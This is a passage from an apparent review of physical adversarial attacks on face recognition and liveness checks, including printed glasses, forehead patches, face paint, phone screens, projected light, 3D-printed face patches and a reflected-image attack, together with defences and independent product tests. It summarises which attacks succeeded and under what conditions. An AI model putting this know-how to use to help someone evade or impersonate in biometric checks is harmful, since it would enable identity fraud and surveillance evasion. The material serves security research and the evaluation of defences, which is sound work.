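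For the physical test, ten people wore the patch and walked towards a camera, indoors and in daylight, while moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72 per cent of video frames and FaceNet in 92 to 99 per cent. FaceNet's physical rates are not directly comparable with its lower digital ones, because the researchers changed the measure. In the digital test, they counted pairs of pictures whose score fell below the verification threshold. In the physical test, they counted frames in which a face from a large database matched better than the wearer's own photographs, which can happen even when the wearer still scores above the threshold. The physical results include no figures for the same people with a blank patch or no patch.

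### Patches made by a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In *SAP-DIFF*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to design impersonation patches shaped like a face mask. They tested the patches on ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet, using 500 attacker-target pairs from each of two photograph collections. The patches succeeded in 93 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with 33 to 73 per cent for five older methods, including the sticker search.

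These rates all come from digital tests, in which software used a 3D face model to fit each mask to a photograph. The researchers suggest an attacker could print and wear the masks, but they report no test of this.

The claim of black-box access also needs some caution. The attack averaged only 11 to 54 queries per success, depending on the network and the photographs. But the published algorithm computes the gradient of a loss that includes the target network's match score, which normally requires access to the network's internals, so the attack may have relied on more than queries.

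Each patch starts as a blend of the attacker's face and the target's. When the researchers put patches made for one attacker onto 500 other faces, FaceNet matched 99.2 per cent of those faces to the target and ArcFace matched 73 per cent, so the face underneath evidently mattered little. Some of the effect may come from showing the matcher a distorted version of the target's features, which would make the patch partly a photo attack.

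### Face paint

Most make-up attacks have been designed for impersonation and have required a separate pattern for each wearer. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes a simpler method for evasion, in which volunteers paint stripes or chevrons on their faces. All wearers use the same pattern, and the software chooses only its colours, widths and angle. The researchers computed patterns on four networks and tested them on ten.

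They first had an image generator, GPT-5.2, draw the patterns onto 92 photographs of 32 people. With the best pattern, the networks recognised an average of only 26 per cent of same-person pairs. They then painted three of the patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, with and without paint, in five poses and at two distances.

| Paint on the volunteers' faces | Average recognition accuracy |
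|---|---|
| None | 99.5% |
| Random pattern | 94.9% |
| Computed stripes in a restricted range of colours | 82.8% |
| Best computed pattern | 80.2% |

The computed pattern caused about four times as many failures as the random one, so the method works on real skin. But it caused far fewer failures there than in the generated pictures. One large network, IResNet100, recognised 11.7 per cent of the generated comparisons and 95.0 per cent of the real ones.

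Differences in the photographs may explain part of this gap. The generated tests used LFW pictures, in which the same person may appear at different ages and in different light. The researchers took sharp, evenly lit photographs of each volunteer on a single day, so the unpainted faces matched easily. The paint clearly lowered the scores, but often not below the threshold.

### Fabric masks and phone screens

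A patterned fabric mask can cover the lower half of the face without looking out of place where masks are common. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* cites Adversarial Mask, an evasion mask that lowered ArcFace's average score by 0.554 on a set of celebrity photographs and reduced recognition by surveillance cameras to 3.34 per cent. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes SASMask, another mask method, which is designed for impersonation with a realistic pattern.

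Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, displayed the pattern on a phone instead of printing it. Five volunteers held the phone near their mouths in front of an unnamed commercial camera that had already enrolled them. The researchers had no access to the camera's software, so they computed the patterns on three open networks and relied on the patterns also working against the camera. The camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 56 per cent of trials with one version of the patch and 48 per cent with another.

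Three older methods, shown on the same phone, succeeded in only 24 to 28 per cent of trials, with Adversarial Mask the highest. This comparison favours the new patches, because a phone screen covers less of the face than a mask does and the older methods weren't designed for a display. The researchers say plain black, white or random screens did not defeat the camera, but give no rates.

A door camera refuses an authorised user who holds a phone in front of their mouth, but this does not help an intruder get in. The attack would be more useful for evading a watchlist, as long as no guard made the person lower the phone.

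### Projected and infrared light

A projector can change how a face looks without anything touching it, and the attacker can switch to another target by loading a new image. Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, carried out one of the larger physical studies, with 50 volunteers in a room with fixed lighting. They set the match threshold to give a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the limit in NIST's guidelines.

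In the main test, 25 volunteers each tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson. When the researchers had full access to the networks, 23 volunteers succeeded against FaceNet and 21 against SphereFace. The researchers also used patterns computed on FaceNet against a commercial system whose internals they didn't know, and 15 of the 25 succeeded. In a smaller evasion test, all ten volunteers evaded each open network and seven evaded the commercial system.

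Choosing a lookalike didn't seem to help. Ten other volunteers each tried to impersonate the five people in LFW whom the network rated most similar to them. They succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts against FaceNet and 78 per cent against SphereFace, slightly less often than the volunteers who all had the same target.

In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also attempted impersonation, using a small projector and a phone camera. They tested five people and five dummy heads or masks against three open networks and report that nearly 100 per cent of the physical attacks succeeded, even when they computed the projected pattern on one network and tested it on another.

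Their match scores show the margin more clearly. The table shows the averages for the five real people when the attack targeted ArcFace.

| Network used to compute the pattern | Digital score | Physical score |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| MobileFace | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FaceNet | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The threshold was only 0.28, so all three physical averages passed easily. At a threshold of 0.50, only the pattern computed on ArcFace would pass on average. The software also started each pattern from a greyscale picture of the target, so these projections, like the diffusion patches, may contain some of the target's features.

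Infrared light is harder for bystanders to notice than visible light. Nguyen and colleagues mention an earlier attack that used a cap with infrared lamps. A camera with a good infrared filter should be much less vulnerable to this kind of attack.

Researchers have done little work on recognition systems that themselves use near-infrared images. Of the 40 papers on physical attacks in the survey by Wang and colleagues, only one is listed as using near-infrared faces. Results for printed glasses under ordinary cameras don't carry over to these systems, because the printed pattern may disappear in near-infrared.

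### The studies side by side

The table gives the share of attempts, images or video frames in which the attack achieved its aim. For face paint, it gives the share of comparisons in which the networks failed to recognise the face. A dash means the study reports no comparable rate.

| Study | Marking and aim | Access to the model | Wearers | Digital success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
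| Sharif and colleagues, 2016 | Glasses, impersonation | White-box | 3 | 100% | 16–100% |
| Sharif and colleagues, 2016 | Glasses, evasion | White-box | 3 | 100% | 80–100% |
| Sharif and colleagues, 2019 | Glasses, impersonation | White-box | 3 | 88–100% | 3–100% |
| Sharif and colleagues, 2019 | Glasses, evasion | White-box | 3 | 100% | 81–100% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Projected light, impersonation | White-box | 50 in the whole study | – | 78–93% |
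| Nguyen and colleagues | Projected light, impersonation | Black-box, commercial | 25 | – | 60% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Projected light, impersonation | White-box and transfer | 5, plus 5 dummy heads or masks | – | Nearly 100% |
| Wang and colleagues, *SAP-DIFF* | Generated mask, impersonation | Queries | None | 93–98% | – |
| *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* | Forehead patch, evasion | Queries to ArcFace, transfer to FaceNet | 10 | 69–87% | 63–99% |
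| *Adversarial Camouflage* | Face paint, evasion | White-box and transfer | 20 | 74% | 20% |
| Leonenkova and colleagues | Phone screen, evasion | Transfer, commercial camera | 5 | – | 48–56% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the methods, because the studies used different networks, thresholds and definitions of success. Comparing digital and physical results within a single study is more informative, though even there the measure may change, as it did for the forehead patch.

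### Printing, pose, light and distance

In the 2019 eyeglass study, most failed impersonations involved frames with many pixels close to pure black or pure white, which the printer couldn't reproduce. Projectors also reproduce patterns imperfectly. Jiang and colleagues found that scores fell by an average of 14 per cent between the digital image and the projected one, even after they adapted the patterns to the projector's resolution and colours.

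The effect of head pose on an attack depends on the type of network. Sharif and colleagues analysed all their 2019 images with a statistical model and found that, for VGG networks, turning or tilting the head by 10 degrees roughly halved the odds of success. For OpenFace networks, tilting it up or down by 10 degrees roughly tripled the odds. An attacker who didn't know which type a system used therefore wouldn't know which pose to adopt.

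The same study varied the brightness from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. Evasion still succeeded in 96 per cent of frames and impersonation in 61 per cent, but the researchers had measured how the printed colours changed with the light and adjusted the design accordingly. Without that step, one wearer's average evasion rate dropped from 88 to 40 per cent. Room brightness is a more basic problem for projected light, since a strong lamp or sunlight can overpower the projector. Nguyen and colleagues also saw attacks fail because the projection was out of focus or covered so much of the face that the software no longer detected one.

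The effect of distance is less clear. The eyeglass wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera. The people with forehead patches walked towards it, and the painted volunteers posed at two distances, but neither study separates its main results by distance. A marking covers fewer pixels when the wearer is further away, so its fine detail should disappear first. This matters more for surveillance than for a phone held at arm's length.

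### Strict thresholds and the attacker's aim

A strict threshold makes impersonation harder, as the 2016 glasses experiment showed, but it makes evasion easier. The user in the earlier invented example normally scores 0.72. If face paint lowers this to 0.45, a system with a threshold of 0.35 still recognises the user, but one with a threshold of 0.50 doesn't.

This may explain why several painted volunteers in *Adversarial Camouflage* reported that they couldn't unlock their phones with Apple's Face ID, although most of the open networks still recognised them. The researchers suspect that Face ID uses a very strict threshold. They didn't test this systematically, and Face ID also uses infrared light and depth, so the paint may have interfered with something other than the face matching.

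### Transfer to commercial recognisers

*Face De-Identification* describes transfer to unknown commercial systems without queries as a central challenge for patch attacks. Even between open networks, many attacks can fail to transfer. In the 2019 eyeglass study, 44 to 52 per cent of the frames that evaded a VGG network also evaded the corresponding OpenFace network, but only 20 to 28 per cent transferred in the other direction.

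The *SAP-DIFF* study gives the clearest comparison for impersonation. Wang and colleagues computed some patches on FaceNet alone and others on FaceNet, ArcFace and CosFace together, then submitted the altered photographs to three commercial services.

| Service | Patch computed on one network | Patch computed on three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| iFLYTEK | 6.0% | 19.5% |
| Aliyun | 0.0% | 5.5% |

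The same patches had succeeded in at least 93 per cent of cases against the networks they were designed for. Using three networks to design the patches greatly raised the success rate on Face++, perhaps because its own network resembles one of them, but the attack still nearly always failed on Aliyun. A result on one commercial product is therefore weak evidence about another. The tests were digital, and printing and wearing the masks would probably lower the success rates further.

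Jiang and colleagues submitted ten photographs of projected faces to Face++, Baidu and Tencent and got average confidence scores of about 70, 81 and 46 per cent. They don't report how many of the ten each service would have accepted. The services may use different scales, so Baidu's 81 isn't necessarily a stronger match than Face++'s 70.

The general argument for robustness depends on evidence that a live person can use a marking to pass as someone else. The white-box experiments with glasses and light provide that evidence for several open networks. For commercial systems, the main physical evidence here comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts. This shows that the attack can work on a product, but it isn't enough to estimate how many products are vulnerable.

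### Small samples and generous scoring

Fifteen successes in 25 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 41 to 77 per cent. That range covers only the variation between attackers, because all 25 volunteers had the same target. The eyeglass studies showed that some targets are much harder to impersonate than others.

Counting video frames makes the samples look larger than they are. Sharif and colleagues' 2019 study has about 75 frames per attack, but each set shows one person wearing one pair of glasses in one session. Another 75 frames from the same session would provide almost no information about how the glasses would work for someone else.

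Several studies also count the attacker's best result. Jiang and colleagues took the highest score from three photographs. Nguyen and colleagues filmed for about 30 seconds and counted an attempt as successful if any captured image matched. At 30 frames a second, the attacker would have 900 chances to match. If the frames were independent and each had a 0.01 per cent chance of a false match, an ordinary stranger would match at least once in about 9 per cent of such videos (1 − 0.9999⁹⁰⁰). Successive frames are very similar, so the true figure is probably lower, and chance can't explain success rates of 60 to 92 per cent. But a system that allowed only two or three seconds might stop some of these attackers.

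A larger problem is that Jiang and colleagues and *SAP-DIFF* used the match thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on LFW. The standard LFW test contains only 3,000 pairs of different people, too few to reliably measure a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, let alone 1 in 1,000,000. A bank or phone maker would probably choose a stricter threshold. The attack that cleared its threshold by the most, scoring 0.67 against 0.28, used a pattern computed on the same network it targeted.

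The subjects faced the camera, held still and could try again. This is less of a weakness than it was in the photo experiments, because someone trying to unlock a stolen phone would do the same. The preparation was less realistic, since the researchers could often calibrate the printer, projector or lighting in the room where they ran the test. Someone evading recognition on a street controls neither the camera nor the light. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 26 of the cited studies ran their physical tests in a laboratory set-up, and only four tested complete systems in uncontrolled conditions.

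According to the survey, attack research also tends to lag behind and concentrate on classic recognition models. This may exaggerate the danger from markings. In the face-paint study, two versions of FaceNet recognised people wearing the most effective pattern in only 49 and 55 per cent of comparisons, while three newer networks built on transformers, a more recent design, did so in 91 to 94 per cent. The researchers had computed that pattern with full access to one of the three, TransFace, yet it failed to fool that network on most real faces. A stronger attack than stripes and chevrons might do better. Photographs, by contrast, were generally accepted more often by the more accurate matchers.

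## Experiments with attacks on both checks at once, and with defences

Most experiments with glasses, stickers and projected light tested only the matcher, so they can't show whether a liveness check would have refused the attacker. Flat markings are weak against devices with extra sensors, because a printed sheet over the nose looks flat to a depth camera and may stand out in infrared. To pass both checks, an attacker needs a marking that changes the match and still looks like part of a real face to every sensor.

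### 3D-printed patches on live faces

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed a marking of this kind in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*. They 3D-printed coloured patches shaped like part of a face, usually the eyes and nose, and pasted them onto volunteers' faces. The patches looked much like the face around them in colour, depth and infrared images, whereas flat patches were easy to spot in depth and infrared.

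The patches work on the same principle as computed glasses, except that the software adjusts the shape as well as the colours. When it adjusted each of a patch's more than 35,000 points separately, the surface came out rough, and the patch often failed on networks other than the one used to compute it. Yang and colleagues instead used a statistical model that describes the shape, expression and colouring of any face with 224 numbers. Because the software could change only those numbers, the result always resembled a piece of a face.

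This helped the patches transfer. In a digital test with 400 attacker-target pairs, the researchers computed patterns on ArcFace and tried them on a commercial recognition service. The 3D patches succeeded in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for flat patterns covering the same area.

Some of the success comes from copying the target. Patches computed on another network fooled the commercial service in 85 per cent of digital cases when the computation started from the target's features, and in 42 per cent when it started from the attacker's own. The lower figure suggests that the computed changes also have a large effect. The comparison doesn't include a plain print of the target's eyes and nose, which would have been a useful control.

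For the physical tests, the researchers made patches for 50 attacker-target pairs. On three commercial recognition services, the patches raised the average similarity to the target from between 9 and 24 per cent to between 75 and 84 per cent. Four commercial liveness services passed 41, 46, 48 and 48 of the 50 wearers. These were all passive checks of submitted images, so the wearers didn't have to turn their heads or blink on request.

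### Tests of complete devices

Yang and colleagues also tested four complete devices, which they don't name. Two were phones with colour and depth cameras, and two were door-entry systems with colour, depth and infrared cameras. One device accepted 23 of the 50 attackers as their targets. The researchers tried ten pairs of attacker and target on each of the other three, which accepted 6, 7 and 3 of the attackers.

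The device tested with all 50 pairs also reported its match scores, so the effects of the two checks can be separated. The matcher accepted 33 attackers, and the liveness check then stopped 10 of them and let through the other 23 (70 per cent). Multiplying this device's match rate by the pass rates of the four liveness services would have predicted an overall success rate of 54 to 63 per cent, but the actual rate was 46 per cent.

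The samples are small, so a result of 23 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 33 to 60 per cent, and 3 in 10 with about 11 to 60 per cent. But even 11 per cent is above NIST's recommended IAPAR limit of 7 per cent.

This is direct evidence that a live person wearing a computed patch can pass both checks on a commercial product, even one with depth sensing. The evidence covers four devices from 2023 or earlier, and their makers may have improved them since. The attack takes much more work than holding up a photograph, because each patch has to fit one attacker and imitate one target.

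### A reflection between the face and the camera

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, described a method that leaves the attacker's face bare. It uses Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden figure so that it seems to stand among the actors. Here the glass is between the attacker and the camera, and it reflects a bright picture of the target. The camera records a mixture of the two faces:

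recorded image = (1 − R) × attacker's face + R × picture of the target

where R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9 per cent in this study. If the picture and the face are equally bright, the target appears only as a faint haze. If the picture is ten times as bright, the two contribute about equally (0.90 against 0.91). The attacker doesn't need to compute a pattern or know anything about the matcher, because the reflection contains the target's real features.

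The researchers used pictures of 100 people from an existing collection rather than live participants. A picture on a laptop screen stood in for the attacker's face, and the glass reflected a picture of someone else. They varied the brightness of the reflection and took 8,482 frames from the resulting 100 videos. The table shows how five matchers responded at a false match rate of 1 per cent.

| Matcher | Frames accepted as the target | Frames accepted as an uninvolved third person | Videos with at least one false acceptance |
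|---|---|---|---|
| buffalo_l | 7.3% | 0% | 27 of 100 |
| AdaFace | 5.5% | 0% | 22 of 100 |
| VGG-Face | 2.8% | 0.4% | 19 of 100 |
| ArcFace | 0% | 13.5% | 81 of 100 |
| MagFace | 0% | 0.04% | 2 of 100 |

The frames include very faint reflections, so an attacker who kept the brightness at its best level would succeed more often than the per-frame rates indicate. The per-video results better show what a patient attacker could achieve against buffalo_l or AdaFace. ArcFace looks the most vulnerable, but nearly all of its errors were matches with people who appeared in neither picture, which wouldn't help someone unlock a particular phone. The threshold also made the attacks easier than they would be under NIST's limit for false matches, which is 100 times stricter.

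Fitzsimmons and Czajka also tested three liveness detectors and conclude that the attack largely evades them. Their use of a laptop screen undermines this conclusion, because a working detector should have rejected a face on a screen even with no reflection, and the three detectors passed 90 to 95 per cent of such frames. Adding the reflection at full strength hardly changed one detector's pass rate and lowered the other two, from 90 to 80 per cent and from 95 to 89 per cent.

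The researchers argue that live volunteers wouldn't have changed their conclusions, partly because the matchers recognised the faces on the laptop well. Their argument is reasonable for the matchers, since a good picture matches much as a live face does. But the liveness results mainly show that these detectors miss laptop screens. The study also used no depth or infrared sensors. An ordinary display emits almost no near-infrared light, so an infrared camera would probably record the attacker's face without the ghost.

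Four other detectors looked for morphs, which are pictures that blend two people's faces. When set so that they wrongly flagged 3 per cent of genuine pictures, they missed between 16 and 61 per cent of the ghost frames.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe the attack as breaking all three defences at once, but they measured each separately and give no rate for frames that passed every check. That rate can't be higher than the lowest of the separate rates. At this threshold, at most 7.3 per cent of frames matched the target and passed both the liveness and morph detectors, and the true share may be much lower.

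### Training a matcher against patches

Kilany and Mahfouz divide defences into those that change the model's training and those that leave the model alone but detect or clean up suspicious images. Adversarial training, the most popular defence, belongs to the first group. It attacks the network during training and teaches the network the right answer for each attacked image.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, applied this idea to patches that cover part of an image. Training becomes a contest between two sides, which mathematicians call a minimax problem:

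min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over p of loss( f_θ(x with patch p), y ) ]

Here x is a photograph, y is the correct name, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The term inside the brackets is the largest error an attacker could cause by choosing the patch p. The developer picks the θ that makes this worst error as small as possible on average.

Suppose network A has a loss of 0.1 on plain photographs and 3.0 with the worst patch, while network B has losses of 0.2 and 0.6. Ordinary training would favour A because it minimises loss on plain photographs, while adversarial training would favour B because it minimises loss with the worst patch. B may make more errors on honest users, since its loss on plain photographs is 0.2 rather than 0.1.

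Finding the worst patch would mean computing a pattern for every possible position, which takes too long. Wu and colleagues therefore took a plain grey rectangle covering about 10 per cent of the photograph, tried it in different positions, and kept the position that raised the loss most. They then computed the most harmful colours for that position and trained the network on the altered photograph, labelled with the correct name. They hoped that training against rectangles would also protect against other shapes, since glasses and stickers also cover part of what the camera sees.

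They tested the method on a network that recognised ten celebrities. An older form of adversarial training, which prepares a network for small changes across the whole image, did poorly against computed glasses. Its most robust version identified fewer than 40 per cent of faces correctly under strong attacks, and fewer than 70 per cent without an attack. Training on rectangles worked much better against the glasses and also protected against square patches of various sizes.

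| Share of the image covered by the patch | Accuracy of the ordinary network | Accuracy after training on rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 80.7% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 97.8% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 97.2% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 81.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 24.2% |

On these faces, the defence did not reduce accuracy on images without a patch. In a parallel experiment with road signs, that accuracy fell from 98.4 to 94.7 per cent, so the loss depends on the task. The protection held for patches somewhat larger than the training rectangles, but collapsed when the patches covered a quarter of the image.

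The glasses attack was partly adapted to the defence. Wu and colleagues had full access to each hardened network and computed new colours for the frames to fool it, but they kept the shape of the frames the same. The whole study was digital, with software adding the glasses and patches to photographs, which gives the attacker more control than printing would. Real glasses might therefore be less effective. But the networks only had to choose among ten names, which is much easier than deciding whether a face matches one person closely enough to unlock a phone.

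### The attacker's knowledge and goal

In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a framework for testing how robustness depends on the type of marking, the attacker's knowledge and the attacker's goal. In their main experiment, they attacked five networks trained to recognise 100 people. An attacker who lacked the real network's design or training images had to use substitutes to compute the pattern, which then might not fool the real network. The table gives the range of evasion success rates across the five networks.

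| Marking | Attacker knows nothing | Training images only | Network design only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 3–23% | 3–28% | 26–90% | 98–100% |
| Stickers on cheeks and forehead | 0–5% | 1–6% | 8–92% | 94–100% |
| Face mask with coloured squares | 26–30% | 32–42% | 54–83% | 99–100% |

Knowing the network's design helped the attacker far more than knowing its training images, so a developer who uses a well-known public design gains little by keeping the training data secret. A single robustness figure can also be very misleading. In the table, the same glasses attack on the same network succeeded in 3 per cent of cases or 98 per cent, depending on what the attacker knew.

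The framework treats evasion and impersonation as separate goals, but the table gives rates only for evasion. These rates are a poor guide to the chance of unlocking another person's phone, which requires impersonation. Impersonation is usually harder, as it was with Sharif and colleagues' printed glasses.

Systems that compare two faces were easier to evade than those that choose a name from a list. Attackers with no inside knowledge of the system used glasses to evade verification by VGGFace in 79 per cent of cases and by FaceNet in 54 per cent. When systems of the same design chose among 100 names, the rates were 23 and 13 per cent. Verification may be easier to evade because the attacker only has to push the score below a threshold and doesn't have to make another name score highest.

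Tong and colleagues also tested whether one pattern would work for many people. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, a single mask pattern shared by 20 faces succeeded in 56 to 91 per cent of cases, while shared glasses succeeded in 2 to 62 per cent. A shared mask pattern would be cheaper to produce than a separate one for each wearer.

They then retrained all five networks with Wu and colleagues' rectangles and attacked them again. The retrained VGGFace network was fairly robust to glasses and stickers, with an accuracy above 70 per cent, but masks still succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against it and three of the others. Retraining cut the masks' success against the fifth network, FaceNet, from 100 to 24 per cent, but gave it much less protection against glasses and stickers.

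A defence that works for one marking and one network may therefore fail when either changes. The comparison gives only attack success rates, so it doesn't show how much the retraining reduced ordinary accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz also note that computing attacks throughout training slows it down.

### Detecting physical and digital attacks together

A bank's app has to deal with both photographs held up to the camera and face swaps injected into the software. Developers have usually trained a separate detector for each. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning*, argue that separate detectors are weak against unknown or mixed attacks and more complicated to run than a joint detector, which learns from both kinds of fake and gives one answer, genuine or attack.

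Joint training is difficult because the two kinds of fake leave different traces. A print may show paper texture and dull colours, while a face swap may show a faulty edge where the new face meets the old one. If some people appear only in fakes, a detector can also learn to recognise those people instead of the signs of a fake. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues recorded 2,875 people and made fakes of each by 54 methods, 14 physical and 40 digital.

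*Mixture-of-Attack-Experts with Class Regularization for Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *SUEDE* (2025) describe two other joint detectors. Both use groups of small networks called experts, which can specialise in different traces. *DINO-VPT* (Gallin-Martel, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares these designs with its own on UniAttackData, an older, smaller dataset. In one test, the training data included every type of attack. In the other, the detectors were trained on digital attacks and tested on physical ones, or the reverse. The error is the average of APCER and BPCER.

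| Detector | All attack types seen in training | Physical or digital attacks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 0.37% | 15.13% |
| *SUEDE*, 2025 | 0.36% | 11.99% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 0.33% | 10.38% |
| Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026 | 0.07% | 0.63% |

The three detectors from 2025 made about 30 to 40 times as many errors when a whole category of attack was missing from their training data. The 2026 detector seems to have solved this problem, but the researchers trained it on imitations of the missing attacks. For physical attacks, they distorted the colours of genuine photographs to mimic prints, added wavy bands to mimic screens, and labelled the results as attacks. For digital attacks, they imitated the distortions that face swaps produce. Without these imitations, the detector's error was 16.55 per cent.

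Imitating a known threat is sensible when real examples are scarce. But the developers had to know what was missing, so 0.63 per cent isn't a fair estimate for an attack nobody has anticipated. Gallin-Martel and colleagues left out imitations of adversarial images because they had no reliable way to produce them.

In July 2026, Jiang, Yu and colleagues used a wider range of fakes in *Unified Face Attack Detection via Fine-Grained Semantic Guidance*. They trained a detector on fakes made by 10 methods and tested it on fakes made by 30. During training, the detector also learned from written descriptions of the flaws in each image, such as a mismatch in skin tone between face and neck. Its average error rate was 12.3 per cent, compared with 15.9 to 19.3 per cent for networks trained on images alone. If it made both kinds of error at the same rate, it would miss about one attack in eight and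 reject about one genuine user in eight.

The BPCER, the share of genuine faces wrongly rejected, measures a liveness detector's loss of ordinary accuracy. These averages combine the BPCER with missed attacks, so they don't show that loss separately. Gallin-Martel and colleagues' design may also be worse at detecting simple copies. On the four standard datasets of prints and replays, its average error was 9.71 per cent, compared with 7.63 per cent for Feng and colleagues' earlier network from the same laboratory.

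None of the attacks in these tests adapted to the detector, because the fakes came from fixed datasets. UniAttackData's physical attacks are prints and replays, and its adversarial attacks are edits to digital images, so it includes no live person wearing a computed marking.

### Why a defence needs new attacks

A real attacker can choose a method after the developer has released the defence. In the minimax formula, the attacker picks the worst patch for the current network. A test with an old patch measures only the loss for that patch, and the worst patch does at least as much harm.

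In the earlier example with invented scores, a stranger's glasses raise the match score to 0.45, above the threshold of 0.35. After the developer retrains the matcher, the same glasses score 0.20, and the defence appears to work. But the attacker computed those glasses for the old matcher. New glasses computed for the retrained one might score 0.38 and pass the match threshold.

Even a familiar attack can make a network look more robust than it is if the tester stops too early. Wu and colleagues trained one face network to resist small changes to the whole image, then attacked it with changes twice as large as those it had trained on. The network still identified 31 per cent of faces correctly after 7 steps of computation, but only 10 per cent after 20.

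Defences that clean up the image have the same problem. According to *Face De-Identification*, software that removes noise may neutralise a physical patch by treating it as noise. That would stop a patch designed without the software in mind. But an attacker who knew about the software could simulate it when designing the patch, as designers of printed glasses already simulate lighting and head pose, and look for a pattern that still works after the noise is removed.

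A convincing test would give the attacker full knowledge of the defence, time to compute new patterns and a free choice of shape. It would also have people wear the markings in front of a complete system, because a hardened matcher and a liveness check may stop different attackers. The experiments on patch training and joint detection did not do this. Yang and colleagues tested complete devices, but they computed their patches only to fool the matcher and relied on the realistic shape to pass the liveness check. An attacker who also optimised the patch against a liveness detector might pass that check more often than the 23 out of 33 in their test.

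## Independent tests of liveness products

A company can train its liveness check on the same public datasets that researchers use for testing. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, warn that such a product will do better in the test than on unfamiliar images. An outside tester can prevent this by recording new attacks and keeping them from the developers.

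Outside testers can also fix each product's settings in advance, so nobody picks a favorable threshold after seeing the scores. Because the testers use the same attacks on every product, customers can compare results directly.

Howard and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. In a technology test, the tester runs stored images through the software. This is cheap and easy to repeat but leaves out the user. In a scenario test, volunteers use the product in a staged setting. An operational test takes place where people actually use the system, so it is the most realistic and the hardest to repeat.

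### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

In early 2023, NIST ran a technology test of 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers. All were passive software that worked on ordinary colour images, with no depth sensor, infrared lamp or random challenge. Ngan and colleagues tested them on about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations, nearly all of them still images.

For each algorithm, they found the threshold at which it rejected 1 per cent of the genuine images, then measured the share of attacks it missed. They also found the threshold at which it missed 1 per cent of the attacks, and measured the share of genuine images it rejected. The table gives the best result for each type of impersonation attack.

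| Attack | Attack images | Attacks missed at 1% BPCER | Genuine images rejected at 1% APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph on paper or a tablet | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with the edges out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% |

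Four algorithms detected all of the photographs. Most of these images showed the attacker's hands and the edge of the paper or tablet. When those were out of view, every algorithm made more errors, and the best one missed about seven of the 1,417 attacks. This supports the suspicion from the laboratory studies that detectors rely partly on the surroundings.

NIST planned to keep all nine types secret, to discourage developers from tuning their software to particular attacks. It later named three types that several developers could detect well. The other six therefore include the ones the software handled worst.

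A customer who bought a single algorithm would get worse results than the table suggests, because no algorithm was best in every row. When Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the combined score outperformed the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack.

Detecting evasion was harder than detecting impersonation. Only 27 algorithms attempted it, and the best of them missed 62 per cent of type 4 attacks at a BPCER of 1 per cent. The best impersonation detector missed 13 per cent on the same number of type 4 images.

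These results are for prototypes from 2023, and current products may do better. Howard and colleagues list no later NIST round in their 2026 review of earlier evaluations.

### The LivDet-Face competitions

NIST set each algorithm's threshold using the test images themselves. LivDet-Face, an academic competition, uses a stricter rule. In 2024, algorithms scored each image from 0 to 100, and the organisers announced beforehand that 50 or more would count as genuine. The test, described in *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)* (Igene, Hossain and colleagues, 2024), had 15,277 attack images of nine types and 2,235 genuine images. The organisers supplied no training set and kept two of the attack types secret.

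Eight of the nine image algorithms rejected more than 10 per cent of genuine images, and one rejected 98 per cent. The scoring rules contributed to this, because the organisers counted a failure to process an image as an error if the image was genuine but as a correct rejection if it was an attack.

The competition ranks entries by the average of APCER and BPCER. An anonymous team narrowly beat the company ID R&D, which entered as IDLiveFace.

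| Error in the 2024 image category | Anonymous winner | IDLiveFace |
|---|---|---|
| Prints missed | 12.72% | 2.42% |
| Replays missed | 3.61% | 0.01% |
| Faces projected onto a screen missed | 35.07% | 0% |
| All attacks missed | 8.52% | 0.46% |
| Genuine images rejected | 1.34% | 10.60% |
| Average used for ranking | 4.93% | 5.53% |

A bank would probably prefer IDLiveFace, which missed far fewer attacks, while a border gate might prefer the winner. The winner's overall miss rate of 8.52 per cent also depends heavily on the mix of images. More than half of the attacks were replays, which it detected fairly well, and an attacker with a projector would have had a much higher chance than that of going undetected.

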